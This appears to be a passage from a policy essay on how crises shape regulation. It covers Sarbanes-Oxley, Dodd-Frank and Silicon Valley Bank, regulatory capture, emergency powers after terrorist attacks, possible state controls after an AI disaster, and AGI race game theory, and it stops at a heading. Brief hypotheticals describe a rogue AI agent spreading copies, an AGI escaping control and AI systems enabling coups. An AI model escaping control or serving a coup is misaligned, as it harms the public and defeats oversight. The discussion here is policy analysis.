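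The most disputed provision, section 404(b), requires an outside auditor to check a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and theft. In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the law. The clearest estimate of the cost to small companies came from Peter Iliev, who compared companies with just over $75 million in publicly held shares to those with just under, which the SEC had allowed to delay compliance. The two groups were otherwise similar, so a difference in their audit fees should mostly reflect the rule. He found that the rule raised fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for an average company in the comparison, which was worth about $135 million.

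Large companies paid more in total audit fees than small ones, but much less relative to their revenue. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion.

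In 2007 the accounting board that the law had created let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks, and these costs fell by roughly a quarter. The SEC kept postponing the requirement for the smallest companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act, which was also written after a crisis. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly public companies for up to five years.

Losing the exemption is still expensive. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company became subject to the check, though the sample was too small to represent all companies.

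The benefits are harder to measure. Coates and Srinivasan cite a study in which auditors uncovered 24% of corporate frauds after the law, up from 6% before it. But the law covered nearly all large public companies at once, which left researchers without a good comparison group. Executives who had watched Enron collapse might have become more careful without the law.

Some of the supposed harm is equally doubtful. American companies invested less after 2002, but the decline had begun by 1999, and small companies exempt from section 404 also cut their investment. However, newer research presented at a House hearing found that young companies affected by the law did less research and produced fewer patents, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the law had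 done more good than harm.

Neither theory predicts this history very well. Romano expected mistakes to stick, but regulators and Congress have repeatedly loosened the most expensive requirement. Coffee expected protections to erode, but the accounting board and the limits on consulting survived. Services other than auditing fell from 51% of the fees auditors received from their audit clients in 2002 to 21% in 2005.

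The 2007 change also looks more like a correction than a concession to industry. It kept the check but removed work that did little to prevent fraud, and Coates and Srinivasan point out that Congress had deliberately given the board the power to make such changes. Coffee himself accepts that crisis laws contain flaws and says the later phase usually removes them. However, outsiders may be unable to tell a correction from a favour to lobbyists.

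They can be hard to tell apart. In May 2026, the SEC proposed exempting companies with less than $2 billion in publicly held shares from the outside check, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. About 81% of reporting companies would qualify for the proposal's lighter rules, but they account for only about 6.5% of the market by value. That could be a sensible way to remove a heavy burden while protecting most investors' money. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected that Congress had meant the relief for growing companies to be temporary, whereas the SEC would make it the norm for public companies.

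### Dodd-Frank and Silicon Valley Bank

Romano's account fits the origins of the Dodd-Frank Act better. President Obama signed the act, a response to the 2008 financial crisis, in July 2010. The commission Congress had appointed to investigate the causes of the crisis did not report until six months after the law passed. The act also includes a section, unrelated to the collapse of American banks, that makes companies disclose whether their products contain certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours.

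Yet Congress also drew on what regulators had learned during the crisis. In 2009 regulators had tested whether the largest banks could survive a deeper recession, and the law required such stress tests regularly. Coffee (2018) thinks they may have been the law's most useful part.

The law left much of the detail to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk counted nearly 400 required rules, and after four years regulators had finished only about half. The SEC took until 2022 to complete a rule that makes companies recover executives' bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts. Coffee sees such delays as the downward half of the curve. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano traces the costly implementation to the law's political origins. Both explanations could be true, since a Congress in a hurry leaves hard questions to regulators, and lobbyists can then spend years trying to influence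 the answers.

Ziegler and Woolley (2015), in *After Dodd-Frank*, studied how regulators wrote the rules on derivatives trading and on risks to the financial system as a whole. They found that small advocacy groups formed alliances with other organisations and kept industry from dominating as much as it had in earlier reforms. A few people whose job is to read draft rules can therefore reduce the large lobbying advantage that Coffee describes.

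In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Members of both parties voted for the change. Greg Becker, the head of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked for a higher threshold in 2015, telling senators that banks like his did not pose systemic risks.

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and they were trying to take out another $100 billion the next day when regulators closed the bank. The government then guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit, because officials feared the panic would spread.

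Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, blamed the bank's managers first, but he also blamed the looser rules. He reported in April 2023 that the bank's cash and easily sold assets in December 2022 were about 9% below what the old rules would have required. Under those rules, the bank would have had to fix the shortfall and would have faced stress tests sooner. He also thought the change in policy had made supervisors slower to act, because they felt they needed more evidence before criticising a bank.

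Others doubted that the old rules would have saved Silicon Valley Bank. Greg Feldberg of Yale estimated from the bank's public accounts that it would have passed the cash test comfortably. Its customers tried to withdraw about 85% of its deposits in two days, and no ordinary cash requirement is designed for a run that large. The 2022 stress test assumed very low interest rates, but the bank failed because rates rose. Supervisors already knew about many of its problems and had 31 unresolved findings against it when it collapsed.

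Some of the people who argued about this had a stake in the answer. Barr had helped design Dodd-Frank at the Treasury. Barney Frank, whose name is on the law, denied that regulators had been lax with banks of this size. He was a director of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank.

On this evidence, the higher threshold probably removed some chances to catch the problem early, but it is hard to call the change the main cause. The episode still supports Coffee's argument. Congress relaxed the rules for a class of banks because it judged they were not systemically dangerous, and five years later the government treated one of them as systemically dangerous. The renewed interest in strict rules also faded quickly. In July 2023 regulators proposed that large banks hold more capital to absorb losses. After a long campaign by the banks, Barr said in September 2024 that he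 would cut the planned increase for the largest banks by about half.

### How a strict rule can help the firms it regulates

Becker wanted a weaker rule, as people usually expect companies to. But a company may also welcome a strict rule that hurts its competitors more.

The simplest reason is that some compliance costs are nearly the same for every company. Suppose that after the invented blackout, parliament requires every developer of AI agents to run a testing programme that costs $20 million a year:

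| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $40 million |
| Cost of the programme | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 50% |
| Profit before the rule, at 10% of revenue | $1 billion | $4 million |
| Profit or loss after the rule | $980 million profit | $16 million loss |

The small developer will probably close or sell itself to the large one. If the large developer gains $100 million in sales from the customers of this and other small developers, and earns 20% on those sales, it recovers the $20 million. Any further gain makes the rule profitable for it. This can happen even if the large developer's managers didn't plan it or support the rule.

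Real costs are seldom completely fixed. Relative to revenue, the small company's burden in the example is 250 times the large company's, while in the GAO's Sarbanes-Oxley figures the smallest companies' burden was about nine times that of the largest. A ninefold difference is still enough to matter in a business with thin profits.

Licensing can protect established firms more directly, because a newcomer needs permission to compete. From 1938 until the late 1970s, the US Civil Aeronautics Board allowed no new airlines onto the main national routes, although dozens applied. Established firms know the regulator's staff and can argue that the market already has enough suppliers. They may also persuade the regulator to make their methods the standard that newcomers must meet.

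Such rules often have sincere supporters as well as supporters who profit from them. The economist Bruce Yandle explained this combination in 1983 using laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups did not have to coordinate. Politicians could justify the laws publicly with the Baptists' arguments while privately accepting the bootleggers' help.

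Yandle's theory is most useful for explaining why a law takes one form and not another. In the 1970s, environmentalists wanted cleaner air. A limit on sulphur emissions would have let power companies choose the cheapest way to comply, which was often to burn coal from the western states, which was cleaner than eastern coal. But after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new plants had to install equipment to remove sulphur whichever coal they burned. This gave environmentalists a rule, but a more expensive one that helped eastern mines by removing much of the western mines' advantage.

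### Licences, audits and open-weight models

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models. Within weeks the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms to argue that company heads who wanted such rules were the bootleggers and worried researchers were the Baptists. On this view, licensing would turn a few companies into a protected cartel, and the ideal time for them to ask for it would be after a disaster. Andreessen had an interest too, since his firm invests in start-ups that might have to pay for licences.

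The capture argument is strongest where the established companies are also the experts. After a disaster, a government will want advice quickly, and the companies that build frontier models have much of the knowledge of how to test them. They could sincerely recommend the tests they already run.

But large AI companies have not welcomed every strict rule. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes, and the governor vetoed it. A company may want a mild licence but oppose strict liability, in which case regulatory capture would be more likely to produce weak rules than high barriers to entry.

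Supporters of regulation also reply that a law can exempt small developers. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and also have annual revenue above $500 million. The small developer in the example would be exempt from those duties. This is a good answer to the claim that any AI safety law must badly hurt start-ups, but thresholds have problems too.

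A company just over the revenue threshold can still face a heavy burden. A $20 million programme would cost a company with $501 million in revenue about 4% of that revenue, while a competitor with $499 million would pay nothing. Sarbanes-Oxley exempted companies with less than $75 million in public shares, and Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that some of them invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, apparently to stay below that limit.

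Compute thresholds also come to cover smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. If the price halves every two years, the same computation would cost about $35 million four years later. Lawmakers can raise the threshold, but every review gives companies another chance to lobby, as the banks did before 2018.

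If AI developers are required to have audits but choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor may lose customers. Levitt had the same worry about accountants. Sarbanes-Oxley offers a partial model. It restricted the other services, such as consulting, that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and it created a board to inspect auditors, funded by mandatory fees on companies. But the studies Romano reviewed gave little reason to expect that the limits on consulting would improve audits.

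Safety and commercial arguments are especially hard to separate for open-weight models. A rule that requires developers to be able to switch off a dangerous model would in effect ban publishing its weights. That might be justified for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it would also remove a free alternative to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Other companies have a commercial interest in opposing such a ban. Meta, for example, published its Llama models partly to avoid depending on a competitor's technology.

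The coal mine example suggests looking at the form of the rule. A ban on publishing any model above a certain size would protect sellers of closed models most. A ban limited to models that fail a test for specific dangerous abilities would address the same danger and leave more competition, provided the test was reliable and the sellers didn't run it.

Exempting small companies can also defeat the purpose of a law. Revenue is a poor measure of danger. In 2025, for example, the AI company Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion without a product to sell. The small developer could have made the agent that caused the hypothetical blackout, and an exemption would have saved that developer the $20 million but also let it skip the test that might have found the fault.

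Parliament could instead have a public laboratory test both developers and charge them in proportion to revenue. To cover $40 million of testing, the large company would pay a little under $40 million and the small one about $160,000. The large company would pay nearly twice as much as under the original rule and lose the advantage over its rival, so it would have good reason to lobby against the change.

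## How terrorist attacks expand state power, and what the AI equivalent would be

Governments often gain new powers within weeks of a terrorist attack, whereas lobbyists for banks and accountants can spend years reshaping a law after a financial crash. Most of the powers gained after an attack go to the executive, meaning the president or prime minister and the ministries, police and intelligence agencies under them. An AI disaster could follow either pattern. If people blame a careless company, as they might after the hypothetical blackout, the politics would probably resemble those after Enron. They would look more like the politics after the September 11 attacks if people blame someone who deliberately used AI to kill, and fear that others will do the same.

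### Why attacks favour the executive

After an attack, the executive has most of the information. Police and intelligence agencies know who they suspect and whether they expect another attack, and they can't publish much of this without helping the attackers. A legislator who doubts that the police need a new power has to argue with officials who have read files she hasn't.

The public also rallies behind its leader. Rubin (2011), in *Freedom and Order*, reports that George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 52% to 88% after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The share of Americans who feared becoming victims of terrorism rose from 34% to 58%.

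Legislators then have to think about the next attack. If a senator votes against a wiretapping law and terrorists strike again, her opponents will blame her, whether or not wiretaps would have helped. If she votes for it and the police abuse it, the victims will probably be few and unpopular, and they may never find out. So she may vote for the law even if she thinks wiretaps won't help.

These pressures don't always produce a harsh law. Bush signed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks, but Bill Clinton didn't sign a major counterterrorism law until a year after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people. Fear creates an opportunity, but Rubin attributes such differences mainly to the head of government, who decides how to describe the threat and whether to ask for new powers. Congress can still refuse, as it did with some of the wider wiretapping powers Clinton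 asked for after Oklahoma City.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* that legislatures are right to defer in an emergency, and that the usual checks on the executive should loosen, because only the executive can act quickly enough. Rubin replies that speed matters for rescue work and military action, but hardly ever for permanent laws about surveillance or detention. In an AI emergency, an order to shut down data centres might have to come within hours if copies of a rogue agent were still spreading, but a licensing law could still wait for a proper debate.

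### The Patriot Act and what Americans wanted

Attorney General John Ashcroft gave Congress a draft bill eight days after the attacks. A House committee negotiated a milder version and approved it unanimously, but House leaders replaced it with one closer to the administration's. The House passed the final bill by 357 to 66 on 24 October and the Senate passed it by 98 to 1 the next day, while investigators were still looking for whoever had posted anthrax to Senate offices. Bush signed it on 26 October. The law made it easier for the government to search homes secretly, follow people's communications and obtain business records. Some of its surveillance powers resembled ones Congress had refused to give Clinton.

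A survey that began a few weeks later suggests that the public had not asked for all of this. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports the results of Darren Davis and Brian Silver's telephone survey of 1,488 Americans between November 2001 and January 2002. Although 84% were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, nearly 55% were generally unwilling to give the government broader powers if that meant limiting constitutional protections. Larger majorities opposed monitoring phone calls and emails (66%) and searching suspected terrorists without a warrant (77%). But 54% supported a national identity card, and 71% wanted to make it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation.

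*Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but that those who distrusted the government were reluctant to give up liberties however threatened they felt. African Americans were much less willing than white or Latino respondents to trade liberties for security, even after Davis and Silver adjusted for other differences. Liberals usually supported liberties more than conservatives did, but moved towards the conservatives' position when they felt a serious threat.

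The share of Americans who trusted their political authorities rose above 60% after the attacks, the highest level since 1966, but fell back to about 30% by late 2004, according to a review of Davis's later book that the political scientist Bruce Russett wrote for the Independent Institute. People also became less willing to trade liberty for security, but by then the law had been in force for three years. Congress had given some of its surveillance powers an expiry date, but made most of those permanent in 2006. Bush had also declared a national emergency on 14 September 2001, and according to Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies, a Dutch research project on the history of security, later presidents kept renewing it.

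If Davis and Silver are right, an American government that few people trusted would get a smaller rise in public support after an AI disaster than Bush got after September 11. But that support would only need to last long enough for the government to pass a law expanding its powers.

### Britain, France and Norway

By 14 December 2001, Britain had its own law, which let the home secretary detain foreigners indefinitely without trial if he suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. Usually he could not deport them because they might be tortured at home. To do this, the government had to declare an emergency and suspend some of its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. No other European country did so in response to the September 11 attacks. The government detained fewer than twenty men, many of them in Belmarsh prison in London.

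In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the detention power by eight to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency but thought the response made little sense. British suspects could be just as dangerous, but the power applied only to foreigners. A detainee could also leave prison by agreeing to leave the country, even though the government considered him too dangerous to release.

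The court could only declare the law incompatible with human rights, so the men stayed in detention until Parliament replaced the law in March 2005. The new law let ministers impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on whom a suspect could meet. These "control orders" were milder than prison. But the judges had objected to treating foreigners differently, and Parliament responded partly by making British citizens subject to the orders too.

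Parliament granted only part of what the government wanted after four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005. Tony Blair wanted the police to be able to hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge. The House of Commons rejected this in November by 322 votes to 291, with 49 members of Blair's own party voting against him, but agreed to 28 days, twice the existing limit. The limit returned to 14 days in 2011.

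France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, while gunmen and bombers were killing 130 people in and around Paris. The government used an existing law, passed in 1955 during the Algerian War. A week later the National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend the emergency. Officials could now order house searches and house arrests without asking a judge first. The police carried out more than 4,000 searches, most of which found nothing related to terrorism. Officials also put at least 24 environmental activists under house arrest before that winter's climate conference in Paris.

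The emergency proved hard to end. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande said it would end later that month, but that evening a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and parliament extended it again. It ended in November 2017, after six extensions, when a new law made milder versions of the main emergency powers part of ordinary law. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, but to an area at least the size of a municipality rather than to his home, and they could search homes only if a judge agreed beforehand. These powers were originally temporary, but parliament made them permanent in 2021.

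Norway took a different course. On 22 July 2011 Anders Breivik, a far-right extremist, killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then shot 69 more at a Labour Party youth camp. Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg, the Labour leader, promised more democracy and openness. The government declared no state of emergency, and an ordinary court tried Breivik in public. An independent commission found that the police had been too slow and that officials had failed to carry out a decision to close the street where he parked the bomb. Its findings led mainly to better police preparation. Norway did make it a crime for someone acting alone to prepare a terrorist attack, but it did so in 2013, two years after the attacks, to address a gap that the case had exposed.

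Norwegians trust their government a lot, so Davis and Silver's results might have led us to expect them to accept harsh measures. Stoltenberg did not ask for any, which supports Rubin's emphasis on leaders. He was also in an easier position than Hollande, because the police arrested Breivik the same day, and Breivik had acted alone and belonged to no foreign network or minority that a frightened public could turn against. If a person released a pathogen and was caught with the only sample, the government would be in a position like Norway's. If he had used a model that anyone could download, its position would be closer to France's, because others could do the same.

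### Evidence from many countries

Four countries are too few to show what usually happens, but *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) compares 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More terrorist attacks made a state of emergency more likely. Governments were less likely to declare one in an election year, supposedly because they expect voters to dislike emergencies, which counts against the view that the public always rewards toughness. After a declaration, repression generally rose substantially. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks.

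The last result doesn't show that declaring an emergency causes terrorism. A government is more likely to declare one when it expects more attacks, as France did with suspects still at large. Repression may also provoke attacks, in which case causation runs both ways. In their book *State of Emergency* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt accept that terrorism, unlike an earthquake, depends heavily on how governments behave. The safest conclusion is that declaring an emergency doesn't reliably stop attacks.

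Constitutions seem to affect what governments do with an emergency. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that governments were more likely to increase repression after attacks if the constitution gave them more discretion in an emergency. It also reports that countries took longer to return to normal when the executive stood to gain substantially more power.

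Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 to study whether emergencies damage democracy. The first version of their study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. The second, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%. The gap between the two versions suggests that both numbers are approximate.

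Even with a 75% increase, the risk in any given year is low, because democracies seldom erode. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), which Lührmann and Rooney wrote for general readers, counts 54 substantial declines over the period. If all 60 countries had been democracies for all 43 years, that would be one decline for every 48 years of democracy, or a risk of about 2% a year. A 75% increase would raise the yearly risk to about 3.5%, and the risk over five years from about 10% to about 16%. That is a serious increase, especially since 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. Still, most democracies that declare an emergency survive it.

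We can't tell how much of the increase the emergencies caused, because a president who already wants to dismantle democracy has more reason to declare one. Emergencies may be a symptom of democratic decline and may also worsen it. In Turkey, for example, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had been weakening the courts and the press for years before the failed coup of 2016. Under the emergency that followed, his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs.

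The type of disaster may also matter. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz examined established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies declared after domestic man-made events were associated with democratic decline, while those declared after natural disasters were not. One explanation is that governments have no one to arrest after a natural disaster. But Rafael Trujillo used a hurricane in 1930 to impose martial law on the Dominican Republic and seize bank accounts, then ruled for three decades. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

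### The powers an AI disaster could bring

A government that wanted to prevent another AI disaster could ask for at least five kinds of power.

| Power | Who would probably hold it | How hard it would be to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI chips and large data centres | A trade or security ministry, perhaps with foreign inspectors | Fairly hard, because the equipment stays in place and other states may rely on the checks |
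| Licences to train or release frontier models | A regulator | Easy in law but hard in politics, because licence holders benefit from it |
| Orders to shut down a model or data centre | A minister, the president or a regulator | Easy for a single order, harder for the power to issue them |
| A ban on open-weight models | The legislature would pass it and a regulator would enforce it | Easy, because developers could publish again after repeal |
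| A single state-run project to build frontier AI | The president or prime minister, through defence or intelligence agencies | Very hard, because the skills, chips and models would all be in one place |

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets out a detailed monitoring scheme. (He is not Matthew Barnett, who expects society to respond strongly to AI without a disaster.) States would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories make them, and let inspectors from rival states check compliance. People could keep using existing models.

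Such a scheme would have to keep growing. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today. After four years at the slowest rate, it would take about 120 chips, and after only two years at the fastest, about three. A government would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers unless it also restricted research, so Barnett includes research restrictions. The government could enforce them by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Many people who would accept inspections of a few enormous data centres would object to that.

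In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American courts would treat two of these powers. The first is licensing, where a regulator could require companies to get approval before training a model, publishing its weights or selling access to it. They think that this would probably survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, but that Congress would have to pass a new law first. The second is secrecy orders on AI research, which would face a much stricter test. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That is difficult in a quiet year and would be easier just after a disaster, when judges are frightened too. Britain's highest court did not rule against the detention law for three years.

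An order to shut down a model can be the right response to an emergency. In the hypothetical blackout, a minister who could switch off the same agent on every other grid might save hundreds of lives, and the order would end when engineers had fixed the fault. But a government could also use this power to shut down a popular model for the last week of an election campaign, and a court might not hear a challenge to the order until after the vote.

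A single state-run project would change the most. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved the programme from the army to a civilian commission, so the arrangement was partly reversible. But the act also made a wide range of information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and that principle still applies eighty years later. Mark and Scher see this principle as a useful precedent for AI research, and point out that there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group having a nuclear weapon.

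### From one attacker to central control

The case for strong central control starts from the number of people who could misuse a technology. Nick Bostrom made this case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made them from sand, glass and a battery.

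Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He describes the present world as having little capacity to prevent crimes or make states cooperate, and enough variety in people's motives that somebody will want to do almost anything.

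Suppose, as an invented example, that an open-weight model lets anyone make a dangerous pathogen, and that one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, would want to. If the police had a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them, they would have only a 45% chance of stopping all 800. The difficulty of stopping everyone explains why Bostrom considers a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, while AI programs look for signs of a crime. He does not say governments should build it now, and he accepts that it could help a despot.

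A mid-sized misuse disaster would make the danger much easier to imagine. The 800 people are a guess until everyone knows the name of one of them. Officials could then say that any of the several million people who downloaded the model could be next. They couldn't recall the model, so they would have to control the people, the computers or the materials. Controls on materials are often the least intrusive. If companies that sell synthetic DNA had to check what their customers were ordering, an attacker with a dangerous model would still lack the DNA he needed. But this works only against attacks that require materials governments can control, and a cyberattack may require only a computer.

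### Which mistake can be reversed

Peter Barnett's main argument is about timing. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks the problem starts before release, because training a model already creates many copies, the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, and no developer can prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy.

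Training a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments that act before anyone has trained a dangerous model mostly have to watch large data centres, but afterwards they may have to watch every small cluster of chips. So Barnett's argument should interest people who care about privacy, because fairly light controls now might prevent a government from demanding intrusive ones later. He also wants governments to act before they are sure, since nobody knows where the point of no return is.

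All fifteen of his entries concern governments becoming unable or unwilling to restrain AI. None covers citizens losing the ability to restrain a government that holds these controls. The economist Bryan Caplan discussed that danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past totalitarian regimes softened or fell partly because their founders died and their successors did not share their zeal, and partly because people could see that life was better in other countries. Caplan feared that better technology for controlling people would make succession less of a problem for such regimes, and that a world government would leave no other countries to compare with. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made a narrower argument in 2024 against merging all Western frontier AI work into one project. Competing projects can check each other and the government, and a single project would remove that check.

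Published weights can't be recalled, because people can copy the files. It is less certain that political control can't be undone, and the record after terrorist attacks is mixed. Britain's detention power lasted a little over three years and France's emergency nearly two, but both countries replaced them with milder powers, some of which lasted much longer. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes five countries in which emergencies helped to weaken democracy, including Hungary, which has lived under successive emergencies since 2015. It covers only countries where democracy had declined, so it can't show how often emergencies have this effect, and it notes that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

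The amount of harm matters as much as whether we can undo it. Nobody can recall a published model that writes mediocre advertisements, but it does so little harm that nobody needs to. A published model's abilities stay fixed unless people improve it, and defenders can prepare for what it does. A government with a monopoly on advanced AI could keep making its systems stronger.

AI could also remove leaders' dependence on human cooperation, which made earlier abuses of power reversible. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law and ordered soldiers to seize the parliament building. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff delayed the soldiers, and some of the security forces hesitated. Enough members got inside to vote to end martial law within hours, and Yoon later lost office. He had needed thousands of people to obey him. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson,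 Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a leader with sufficiently capable and loyal AI systems might not need them.

This makes some of the five powers much more dangerous than others. Monitoring, licences and shutdown orders let a government stop other people from doing things, but officials who abuse these powers still depend on police, clerks and judges. A state-run project gives a government the systems that could replace those people. Licensing that leaves only two companies in the business carries some of the same danger, because a government would only have to pressure those two. So someone can accept Barnett's case for monitoring chips and still have good reason to resist a single project.

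### Development out of sight

Central control can also fail because the work continues out of sight. Peter Barnett describes several ways this could happen. States that expect a ban could stockpile chips beforehand. Militaries may refuse to open their data centres to inspectors. Researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate. Improved methods could also let developers spread a large training run across many small clusters, each below the limit.

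The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly a ban can fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The treaty didn't provide for inspections, so the case is a better argument for verification than against bans. But even strict inspectors would have struggled to get into a secret Soviet military site.

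A secret project would also learn less from mistakes, because it could not exchange reports of near misses with other developers, the way American nuclear companies do. Hugging Face could disclose the July 2026 break-in because it was an independent company with its own reasons to speak. If a security agency had owned both the agents and the computers they attacked, the public and engineers building similar agents elsewhere might never have heard about it.

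## How rival states react: cooperation or a faster race

Rival states can't see into a secret AI project, so they have to guess how far ahead it is. After a disaster such as a blackout, suspicion about a rival's progress could speed up the race. But the disaster could also frighten both governments into slowing down together.

### Why fear might not slow a race

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a warning shot alone would not slow a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work humans do, but much faster. Tan's reason is that an AGI that escapes control would ruin both the state that built it and the state that held back.

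The model has two identical states that care only about their average gains and losses. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and *D* the loss each state suffers if it isn't. If the first state to deploy takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. The state therefore deploys as soon as π*V* is greater than *I*. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

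Suppose *I* is 10 and π is 80%. Each state will deploy once *V* passes 12.5, however bad the disaster would be. But if *D* is 300, deployment is worth its own risks only when *V* is above 87.5. Between 12.5 and 87.5, a state deploys an AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose even more by coming second. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a warning shot convinced both states that *D* was 600, the top of the range would rise to 162.5, but the bottom would stay at 12.5, so the states would deploy just as early.

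A warning could even make rival states deploy earlier if each thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a state believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 78% chance. The worse the disaster, the more those two percentage points matter. When *D* is 300, the state deploys once *V* reaches 5. When *D* is 600, it would deploy even an AGI worth nothing to stop its rival from going first. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who have each justified joining the race partly by their rivals' carelessness or bad intentions.

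The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that if a state waits, its rival deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. The states therefore never compare racing with a world in which both hold back. Tan defends this assumption on the grounds that the race has already begun. The paper contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the harm a war would cause does deter a first strike.

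Holding back probably also reduces the danger somewhat. In the model itself, AGI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it, and a leader with no close rival could spend longer on that work.

Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. One is to require whoever deploys first to post a deposit, which it forfeits if its system is unsafe. The follower doesn't bear this loss, so the loss doesn't cancel out. A deposit of twice *D* would make the leader as cautious as someone who counted both states' losses. Nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, as Tan admits, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat. A regulator could demand a deposit from a company much more easily than from a superpower.

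The other way is to guarantee the loser a share of the gains. In the example with *D* at 300, that share would have to be about 46%, which is a large concession for a state that expects to win.

Inspections alone would help only for a while. A state that knows its rival is years away can take its time, but one that learns its rival is about to win may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. A warning shot could still slow the race if it led governments to adopt such measures. The paper's conclusion is therefore less bleak than its abstract, which predicts that warning shots "will fail to deter AGI acceleration".

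### A game in which both states can stop

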